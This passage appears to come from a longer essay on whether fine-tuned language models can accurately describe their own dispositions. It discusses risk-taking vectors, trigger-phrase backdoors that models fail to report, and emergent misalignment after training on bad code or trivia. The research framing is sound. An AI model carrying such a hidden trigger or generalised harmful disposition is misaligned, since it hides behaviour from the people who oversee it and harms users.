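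Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B. A typical training question offered a smaller guaranteed reward or a 50 per cent chance of a large one, and the model learned to take the gamble. The researchers then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, and had it rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. All of its answers matched its training. A model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly in 85 per cent of answers. Others learned a game in which they had to get someone to say a chosen word without saying it themselves. These models indicated the word less reliably, in 66 per cent of answers for "ring" and 56 per cent for "spring".

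It's tempting to picture the model examining its own habits and drawing a conclusion. The mechanism seems to be much simpler. Bozoukov and colleagues used a method of training called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a small correction. For an input *x*, the layer computes

*Wx* + *cBAx*,

where *c* is a fixed number and training sets *A* and *B*. In the smallest version, *A* is a single row and *B* a single column, so *Ax* is just one number. Whatever the text, the correction adds some multiple of the same list, *B*. If *B* is (2, −1), one text might add (6, −3) and another (1, −0.5), but no text can add (1, 1). This smallest version, in one layer, was enough for the results above.

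A correction of that kind can only push in one direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Gemma 3 12B with a version of LoRA that could combine up to 64 independent directions. They recorded the vector, or list of numbers, that it added to the layer's activations at 20 points in a training example and at 20 points in an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Then they compared all 780 pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 or −1 for vectors that lie along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1, so training had produced what amounts to a single fixed vector that the layer adds to its activations.

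Wang and colleagues also trained such a vector directly, without LoRA. Adding it to the original model worked at least as well for making the model describe itself as risky or safe.

The trained weights repeatedly produce much the same pattern in the activations, even when the subject is a naval campaign, so this disposition involves activity as well as weights.

### Does the vector say anything?

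The vector does badly on the test of information because it adds nearly the same thing whether the model is reading about a lottery or about Nelson, so it can't carry information about either. The constant in the light-from-above calculation had the same limitation. LoRA might add more or less of the vector depending on the text, but a fixed amount works too, so the model doesn't need that variation. A researcher could use the vectors to tell a model trained on risky choices from one trained on safe ones. But that is information for the researcher rather than the model, just as a passer-by can tell the time from the rock's shadow and the rock can't.

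The vector easily passes the test of use, because adding it changes both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.

It is difficult to establish that the vector could be wrong. If it meant "I take risks", it could hardly be false, because it also causes the risky choices that make it true. We could add the vector only while the model answers questions about itself. The model would then describe itself as risk-loving but still choose the safe option. But we could call the vector mistaken only if we already had reason to think it described the model. If it simply makes words like "risk" more likely, it doesn't misrepresent anything.

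Wang and colleagues suggest an intermediate view, that the original model already has a representation of risk or caution that many of its processes use, and that training finds a vector which activates it. To check, they applied the model's final step directly to the vectors and looked at which words scored highest. For one model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several languages, but also "clarinet". Many of the other risk and safety vectors gave similarly readable lists. But the vector from a model that had learned to identify a coded city as Tokyo gave only meaningless strings such as "teger", even though that vector worked to some extent.

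If they are right, the vector for caution has content only because it activates something that has content. But it activates only a concept, which could be part of a belief (I am cautious) or a goal (be cautious). Cocola (2025) found that this concept may not be specific to risk. A model trained on risky choices also favoured livelier answers to unrelated questions, such as preferring a bustling festival to a quiet weekend of reading. When he switched the training to safe choices, both effects reversed together. The connection between the two effects was weaker when the model was trained on lotteries.

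In another experiment, models learned a disposition without learning to describe it accurately. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, and a fixed vector was enough to produce the behavior. Later layers can respond to the same vector differently depending on the rest of the text, and Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger. Yet when asked, these models did worse than the untrained model at reporting that they had a trigger. Betley's models had done better.

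The self-description also does not seem to come from a general ability to introspect. Bozoukov and colleagues found little similarity between the vectors for risk and those for insecure code, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. Adding a code vector produced the trained answer to questions about risk only about 11 per cent of the time.

Models without this special training do even worse. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pushback. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" rather than about themselves did just as well (0.28). *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026)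 notes that earlier studies failed most consistently to link what models say with what they do when testing risk. A large 2017 study also found this gap in people, whose answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another but only weakly with how they behaved in risky tasks.

These findings are compatible with Betley's. Strong pressure from training can change a model's choices and its self-description together, because both depend on the activity that the training changes. Without that pressure, the two may have quite different causes. So a model's statement that it likes risk is decent evidence about its choices only if we have some reason to think the same state causes both.

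### Bad trivia, bad code

A model trained on bad answers in one area sometimes starts to behave harmfully in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training includes no instruction to be harmful in general, so one might guess that the model has adopted an unstated premise, such as "I am the kind of assistant that does harm".

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) supports part of that guess. Models with this kind of training described themselves as more harmful, without seeing examples of their own behaviour. Further training to make them behave well moved their self-descriptions back towards normal. The effect was strong and consistent in models trained on trivia, but weaker in models trained on code, which often replied to unrelated questions with random text or instructions about code.

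The paper infers that the models maintain internal representations that track their own tendencies. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that training shifted the models along one internal direction, as it did with risk, and that harmful answers and unflattering self-descriptions are two effects of that shift. The self-descriptions alone don't show which explanation is right. The results with code also give reason not to assume that every kind of bad training causes the same shift.

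To show that a shared direction is responsible, researchers would have to find the direction in a model trained on bad trivia and remove it from one trained on bad code. If the second model then behaved well outside coding too, the bad behavior from both kinds of training would have a common cause. That would be evidence against the model having learned a bundle of separate habits, which should survive the loss of a direction they don't use. But it wouldn't show that the direction represents a premise, because a direction could affect many behaviors without representing a claim, just as a screen's brightness setting affects every picture on it.

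A premise combines with other beliefs and aims, unlike the aversion of Wright's rat. Suppose someone asks a model to recommend a careful person or system to look after her savings. If the model has the premise "I take too many risks", it should recommend someone else, whereas a model that merely tends to take risks might recommend itself.

### An experiment with wet rails

Researchers could use the same idea to tell a stored premise from a set of separate habits. They could train a network on many separate responses that make sense if the rails in an invented town are slippery when wet, without mentioning slipperiness in the training text. The network would learn to send cyclists down another street in the rain, warn people with prams, and advise riding slowly after the street-cleaners have been. The researchers would then retrain just one response, so that the network sends cyclists along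 the rails in the rain, and test whether the others change too.

| Test | Stored premise about the rails | Separate habits | General tilt towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining, a rider asks where to practise skids in the rain | It sends her to the rails | It sends her to the other street, as it would anyone | It advises her not to try |
| After retraining, a friend asks about taking a pram there | The warning weakens | The warning continues | The warning weakens |
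| After retraining, someone asks about an icy bridge | It still advises care | It still advises care | It advises less care |

The rider who wants to skid is the most useful test, because the premise leads to the opposite of everything the network practised. The bridge is needed because, without it, a general tilt could be mistaken for a premise in the pram test. Researchers would have to make the correction by training, because a network that only read about the correction in the prompt could work out suitable advice on the spot.

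By this standard, the Eiffel Tower edit worked well for travel advice, which resembles the pram test, but badly when the wording changed. The risk vector looks more like the last column, at least if Cocola's festival-goers are typical.

If the network passed all three tests, the researchers could examine its activations. While it advised someone about the pram, they would look for any activity that represented the rails as slippery and replace it with activity from a copy of the network that had learned the rails were safe. If the warning weakened, the weights would have influenced the advice through an active representation. If they found no such activity, and removing every trace their probes could detect did not change the warning, the weights would probably be influencing the advice without an active representation of the premise. The researchers could never be quite sure, since a better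 probe might still find one.
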